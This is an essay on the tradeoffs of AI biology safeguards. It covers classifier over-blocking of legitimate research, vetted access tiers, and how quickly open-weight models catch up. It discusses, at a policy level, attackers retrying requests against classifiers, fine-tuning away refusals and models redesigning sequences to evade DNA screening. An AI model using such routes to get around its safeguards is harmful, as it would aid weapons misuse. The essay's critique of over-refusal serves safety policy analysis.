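The revision moved the classifier's boundary and made the classifier better at distinguishing dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Moving the boundary lets more legitimate requests through but risks missing more dangerous ones, while better discrimination can reduce both errors. Anthropic didn't publish the share of dangerous requests that each version caught, so outsiders can't tell whether the 85 percent reduction weakened protection.

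### Counting blocked requests

Suppose the public sends a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. A strict classifier stops 99 percent of the dangerous requests but also blocks 70 percent of the honest ones, close to the share of biology, medicine and chemistry questions blocked in the outside test. A looser classifier stops 95 percent of the dangerous requests and blocks 10 percent of the honest ones. That drop from 70 to 10 percent is roughly the reduction Anthropic reported. The 99 and 95 percent figures are invented.

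| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 99 | 95 |
| Honest requests blocked | 699,930 | 99,990 |
| Honest requests blocked per dangerous request stopped | 7,070 | 1,053 |

Moving from the loose setting to the strict one stops four more dangerous requests and blocks about 600,000 more honest ones, or about 150,000 for each additional dangerous request stopped. This ratio is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to tighten its default. The strict setting's average of 7,070 understates it by a factor of about 20.

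If a weaker answer costs an honest user $1 on average, the strict setting costs $150,000 for each additional dangerous request it stops. In the earlier invented example, each attacker added $10 million in expected damage. If an attacker needs 50 answers, stopping one dangerous request is worth about $200,000, so the strict setting is narrowly worthwhile. If the average loss is $2, the cost rises to $300,000 and the strict setting is no longer worthwhile. The student with the giraffe question loses a few cents at most, while a drug designer in the middle of a long analysis might lose hundreds of dollars.

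The calculation leaves out repeated attempts, which strengthen the case for the strict setting. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 20 versions of the same request has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one past the loose classifier and an 18 percent chance with the strict one. But 20 flagged requests in a row should trigger a review of the account, so a developer with good monitoring needs the strict setting less.

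### Who can move, and what the others lose

When Fable 5 launched, no biologist could move to a tier for biology. Even a program with open enrollment is for professionals, and students, patients and most nurses will never join one. Anthropic could reasonably reply that these people only need ordinary answers, which the August revision lets them have. But that depends on a better classifier, not on the tier, so a tier can at most justify blocking the kind of work its members do.

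The best defense of the launch is that biologists kept the access they already had. "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos," thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. It was Opus for every request. A biologist who had used Opus 4.8 before the launch could still use it for biology afterward, and could use Fable for much of her other work. In the outside test, Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions.

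This is a good defense of the launch, but it weakens when the public model improves faster than the fallback. In Anthropic's September results for Terminal-Bench-Science, the benchmark of research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 24.7 percent with its safeguards on. The difference is within the margin of error, so scientists probably lost little on such tasks by falling back to Opus 5. Fable 5.1 then scored 52.6 percent, so the same biology safeguards could hold a scientist back much more in September than in August.

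A fallback can also fail to produce an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that software using the API has no fallback unless its developer sets one up. The classifiers also scan files, search results and stored memory, so a paper that a user attached without reading could trigger a block. Anthropic charges users who pay by the token for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model responds, a policy meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task.

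Outside evaluators also had trouble telling which answers came from Opus. When they tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they had to search separate logs to find out, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. That makes it harder for them to measure the strict default's drawbacks.

### How much misuse a strict default stops

Fable's blocked requests go to Opus, so the strict default denies an attacker only the extra help Fable could give. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has no biology fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. Opus still has safeguards, but a skilled attacker could get a lot of ordinary research help from it. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September misuse report got such help even from the company's weakest models.

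The strictest default also can't stop someone who steals the model. In its June system card, Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state making a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It didn't think such states were prioritizing this. The broad classifiers are therefore most useful against capable teams that can't steal a model but could do more with Fable than with Opus. Anthropic thinks the safeguards significantly reduce the risk of novel weapons but hasn't published a figure for that reduction.

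An anonymous biologist argues in *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* (2026) that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants strong regulation of a new one must show that its harms are unusually large compared with its benefits. The writer also fears that other models may have to follow Fable's launch restrictions. The demand for evidence is fair, but meeting it can't require waiting for an epidemic. Anthropic could provide much of the evidence by publishing how many realistic dangerous requests each version of its classifier catches and how much help Opus gives with the same requests.

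### Whether the tier replaces precision

Anthropic's August work shows that a developer can improve its classifiers while planning a tier. But the improvement mostly helped people who would never join one. Anthropic's main answer for professional researchers was trusted access, and the public version of Fable 5.1 brought them no relief.

Anthropic can reply that no classifier can tell a vaccine maker from an attacker who sends the same words. This is true of requests about growing a dangerous pathogen, but less convincing for drug design as a whole, because many drug projects look nothing like weapons work and a more precise classifier could let them through.

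Anthropic's false-positive rate can omit honest requests that its classifier blocks. On its help page, the company says that biology is one of the areas where this rate is lowest. But it defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's intended scope. Drug design is within that scope, so an honest drug designer could have every request blocked and none would count as a false positive. Developers should also report how many honest requests they block, including those the classifier is meant to block.

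### OpenAI's looser default

OpenAI put its strongest life-science abilities into a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, and kept its mainline models generally available for much of biology. The mainline models can answer a student's question, but they give a virologist an overview without the details she needs.

The forum complaint about blocked bioinformatics code suggests that this default also interferes with legitimate work. OpenAI's extra restrictions for users it has flagged don't affect most of the public, but they do little to stop an attacker with a new account.

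OpenAI can keep its default fairly loose only while its mainline models are much less useful to an attacker than GPT-Rosalind. Once that is no longer true, it will have to rely on refusals and classifiers, as Anthropic does. Neither company has published how often its public default blocks legitimate questions from a shared test set, so it isn't clear which company's users are wrongly blocked more often.

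### Should a tier make the default looser?

Contrary to the argument for strictness, OpenAI's design suggests that the public version needs less protection if the most dangerous abilities are restricted to a vetted tier. The tier also takes honest experts out of the public traffic, so a narrow filter can provide most of the protection.

Suppose that 50,000 of the million requests in the earlier example concern professional research, and that these include 90 of the 100 dangerous requests. Blocking all 50,000 would stop about 555 honest requests for each dangerous one. If 80 percent of the honest professional requests move to the tier, that falls to about 111. Blocking the other 950,000 requests would stop the last ten dangerous ones, along with about 95,000 honest requests for each. The tier would hardly change that ratio, because students and patients don't join it. On these numbers, a working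 tier justifies a strict rule for a small professional area and a loose one for the rest of biology.

When a developer sets the default, it should estimate the danger without considering the tier, because an anonymous attacker is equally dangerous whether or not a virologist has Mythos. The tier does affect the burden of a strict default, since honest users who have access can work there instead. But a tier may be closed to foreigners or have a long queue, so the developer should reduce its estimate of the burden only for researchers who already have access. Others could argue that the developer should ignore tiers entirely. Anthropic's decision not to give Opus 5 a biology fallback fits that view, since the company based the decision on what the model can do.

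### A test before tightening

A developer could require any proposed restriction to pass five steps:

1. **Name the added danger.** Testers identify a dangerous task that the public model helps with and the fallback doesn't. If they can't find one, the default stays as it is.
2. **Compare the classifiers.** The developer runs the old and new classifiers on the same real requests without acting on the results, and biologists review a sample of those that only the new one would block. Dangerous requests are too rare to show up in such a sample, so testers write realistic ones and count how many more the new classifier catches. If the additional blocks are mostly coursework, the developer fixes the rules first.
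3. **Measure the loss.** Biologists compare the public model's answers to the blocked honest requests with the fallback's answers.
4. **Count the people who can move.** The developer counts only researchers who already have access to the tier, which for biology at Fable 5's launch was nobody. It then compares the remaining users' losses with the damage it expects to prevent, and drops the change if the losses are larger.
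5. **Set an end date.** The restriction lapses after, say, 90 days unless the developer repeats the first four steps and publishes the results. In June, Anthropic said only that it hoped to narrow Fable's safeguards "as soon as possible", so a laboratory couldn't tell whether to wait or plan its work around another model.

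## What tiers are worth when open-weight models are close behind

A virologist or an attacker whom Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can download another company's open-weight model and ask it the same question. If that model gives similar help a few months after the hosted one, vetting, contracts and monitoring may only postpone the danger. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* states that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive open-weight models are free. How much this weakens the case for tiers depends on how long the delay is and how people use that time.

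### How long the lag is

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months.

Four months may be too short an estimate of the lag. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* notes that the figure uses a generous definition of catching up, and *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public and private benchmarks, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long as public ones indicate. The US government's testers at CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment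 of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

For cyberattacks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for cyber was six to seven months. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its tests. Lags can differ greatly between tasks, and a 2024 Epoch AI report, cited in *Beyond the Binary* (2026), found a range of five to 22 months.

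### What the biology tests show

The broadest recent comparison is from Reflection AI, which had its own model to release. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models on tests that SecureBio wrote. On questions about laboratory work with pathogens of biosecurity concern, all 13 models beat the reference score for human experts.

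SecureBio tested a closed model, GPT-5.5, on three of the same benchmarks in April 2026, shortly before its release and with OpenAI's biology filters off. The table compares SecureBio's scores with the best open-weight result in Reflection's tests.

| Test | Expert reference | Best open model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine molecular biology | 33% | Kimi K3: 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Work with pathogens of concern | 31% | Beam: 61% | 64.7% |
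| Rare expert knowledge | 14% | Kimi K3: 47.9% | 53.2% |

The lag in biological knowledge appears to be roughly three months on ordinary questions and more than seven on the hardest. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became downloadable about three months after GPT-5.5 came out and did slightly better on routine molecular biology. On rare expert knowledge, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2, which came out more than seven months earlier, in December 2025, and scored 56.2 percent on the questions it didn't refuse. However, the two organizations used different setups and graders, and the pathogen test may have changed between April and Reflection's July version.

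These tests also measure only answers to questions, which are just part of what an attacker needs. In a separate trial, Reflection gave 20 people without science backgrounds five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half using Beam and half using Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 percent of the Kimi group's combined score. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish that, because it was far too small and had no group working without AI. An average is also the wrong measure if the worry is the one person in ten who gets a long way.

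Governments have published less about biology than about cyber. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were right. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is about cyber. SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, built with the same method as Epoch AI's, could produce a proper estimate of how far open models lag in biology, but its announcement doesn't include one. A comparison of a current open model with Mythos 5.2 or GPT-Rosalind on the same biology tasks would show what a tier protects, but no one appears to have published one.

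### What open models refuse

SecureBio's refusal benchmark, BioTIER, includes 149 questions that a model should refuse to answer for the public but may answer for verified researchers. That category roughly defines what a vetted tier unlocks. Another 249 questions are so hazardous that SecureBio thinks models should refuse them for everyone.

Reflection ran both sets on 13 models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent of the questions, Beam 64.6 percent and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61.3 percent. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9 percent. SecureBio's own refusal rates were lower, with no open model refusing even half of the questions, perhaps because SecureBio tested different models or ran them differently. In both sets of results, most downloadable models answer most of the questions that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for people they have vetted, though BioTIER doesn't measure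 whether the answers are correct.

Open-weight models that refuse more harmful requests don't provide much protection either, because someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

### Two studies from 2025

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained gpt-oss on them, with web browsing, to make it as dangerous as they could. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's High threshold, and was at most marginally better at biology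 than existing open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

That result was reassuring about gpt-oss, but open models have since improved. On Epoch AI's general index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3 scores 147.3. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6. A higher general score doesn't prove that a malicious team could push Kimi K2.6 over the High threshold in biology. Someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out. Reflection describes no malicious fine-tuning in its biology tests of Beam.

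The other study, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), tested a way to make open models safer before release. Researchers filtered text on dual-use biology out of the training data, then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models had much less knowledge of biological threats but performed as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. They also resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related text, far more than safeguards added after training could withstand. But they could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders an attacker who has the right papers less than one who relies on what the model learned in training.

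Filtering has not become standard since then. For Beam, Reflection removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and promised filters for individual harms in future models. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that filtered knowledge may persist in biological design models in recoverable form. If developers of leading open models did filter well, their lag in dangerous biology could become much longer than their general lag, making tiers on hosted models more valuable.

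### What a delay is worth

Suppose that every attacker is patient and will act on the day a model can help. Restricting the hosted model then prevents an attack only if the attacker can't use the open model when it arrives, or if a defense built in the meantime stops him. Let *s* be the share of the danger that comes from attackers able to run the downloaded model, and *d* the share of their attacks that the new defense stops. The restriction prevents this share of the harm:

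1 − *s*(1 − *d*)

The lag doesn't appear in the formula, but it determines whether the defense is ready. In the table, which uses invented numbers, the defense stops half of all attacks once finished and none before then.

| Lag | Danger from attackers who can run the open model | Time to build the defense | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 20% | 9 months | 90% |
| 12 months | 90% | 9 months | 55% |
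| 4 months | 90% | 3 months | 55% |
| 4 months | 90% | 9 months | 10% |
| 4 months | 100% | 9 months | None |

With a four-month lag, nearly everything depends on whether defenders can finish in time.

The second column measures danger rather than the number of people. Even if the ten trained attackers in the earlier risk example were the only ones who could run an open model, they would account for about 92 percent of the danger, so the 90 percent rows are more realistic than they look.

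Running the model isn't much of an obstacle for such people. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, it needs about 35 times as much memory as Evo 2. That is too much for a laptop, but anyone with money can rent the processors. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus. People who can't run a large model may not have to wait long for a comparable small one. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

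The other assumption is that attackers are patient, and the case for tiers is stronger if they aren't. If one new attacker appears each month and gives up within weeks when he finds no help, a four-month lag stops four attackers for good, even if nobody builds any defenses. It is fair to say that tiers only buy time against a determined state program, but probably not against an angry loner, and nobody knows what share of attackers are of each kind.

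### Can biology use four months?

UK AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones. This works well for computer security, where a company can fix a vulnerability in days. Most biological defenses take longer. A screening company can update its software in four months, but that is too short for a hospital system to rebuild its stockpile of protective equipment. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the first serious bipartisan US legislation to require DNA synthesis screening, but passing a law and getting every manufacturer to comply could easily take longer than the lag.

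Open models may also weaken the defenses. In SecureBio's test of whether a model can redesign sequences to get past DNA screening, Kimi K3 averaged 46.2 percent in Reflection's runs. The test covered only ten sequences, used local screening tools, and involved no actual orders, so the score is weak evidence about commercial screening. It is still a reason to expect *d* to fall if screeners don't improve their methods.

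The delay before open-weight models catch up is most useful when defenders can use the restricted model during it. OpenAI, for example, sponsors access for DNA-screening companies. If a developer instead kept those companies waiting ten weeks for access, more than half of a four-month lag would pass before they could use the model.

### Does the hosted model keep an advantage?

Defenders of tiers say that a hosted model comes with tools, support and computing power. Anthropic's misuse cases offer some support for this, because the researchers hid their locations to use Claude when they could have downloaded an open model. Perhaps they found Claude better, or just easier. But the inconvenience of using an open model would do little to stop someone planning an attack over many months. Open models can also use tools, and three of them completed SecureBio's DNA-assembly design task in every scored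 attempt.

Attackers also differ in skill, so an open model won't help all of them equally. Most participants in Reflection's trial made no progress with a model near the open frontier, and a hosted product that gave them sustained guidance might have got them further. But novices contribute little of the danger in the earlier example. Skilled people contribute most of it and need the least support, and GovAI expects coding agents to let experts test and refine far more designs than before. A single competent person can also remove a model's refusals and post the result for everyone else.

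A better argument for tiers is that open-weight models may still lag in the most advanced abilities even when average scores converge. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 92.9 percent, but on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent and Mythos Preview 57.2 percent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same test but couldn't complete the hardest levels. If biology follows the same pattern, limiting Mythos to vetted users would restrict the ability to design novel agents for longer than the four-month average lag suggests.

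However, the abilities where closed models stay ahead aren't necessarily the ones an attacker needs. Someone who wants to grow a known virus needs help with known methods, and open models already beat the expert reference on questions about those. Closed models may always be ahead of open ones, but some open model will probably be able to do what Mythos can do today eventually, so a tier can protect a particular ability only for a limited period.

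Tiers might slightly lengthen the time before open-weight models catch up if their developers keep pace partly by training on closed models' answers, though these developers can still train on the public version's answers.

### Adjusting a tier as the gap closes

A developer should make this decision separately for each capability, because an open model may match the developer's model on cell culture a year before it does on immune escape. Testers could give the same harmless proxy tasks to the vetted version, the public version and the best open model. They should first remove the open model's refusals and fine-tune it for the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because a serious attacker would do the same. An outside group should run the comparison, because the developer gains customers if the gap has closed and an argument for its program if it hasn't.

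Whether to keep a restriction then depends on how much protection it still provides and how much it costs honest users. Suppose a restriction would prevent $100 million in expected damage a year if no open model could help, and costs honest researchers $20 million a year. Once open models undo more than 80 percent of the protection, the restriction costs more than it saves, and the developer should drop it. If it cost honest users only $100,000 a year, as a block on requests to evade DNA screening might, it would be worth keeping even if open models undid 99 percent of the protection. A developer therefore has no reason to start answering plainly malicious requests just because another model does.

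Before dropping a restriction, the developer can loosen it in stages. A capability that needed project approval could be opened to all vetted users, and later to the public with monitoring. Routine help with ordinary virology is probably near the last stage, but help designing more dangerous variants is not, as far as published tests can show. With a lag of four months, the developer should repeat its comparison with open-weight models every quarter and after any major open release. If it reviewed restrictions only once a year, researchers would spend months applying for help that was already freely available.

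The same reasoning can do damage when a developer publishes weights, because the developer can't reimpose a block on that model if the comparison turns out to be wrong. Reflection rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model causes no material shift relative to comparable open models, and OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2025. If each new open model is slightly more capable than the last, every release can pass this test while the total increase becomes large. Closed developers who then loosen their tiers to match would be following a standard that nobody chose. To catch this, developers should compare each new open release with both the latest open model and a fixed baseline, such as the best open model of January 2026.
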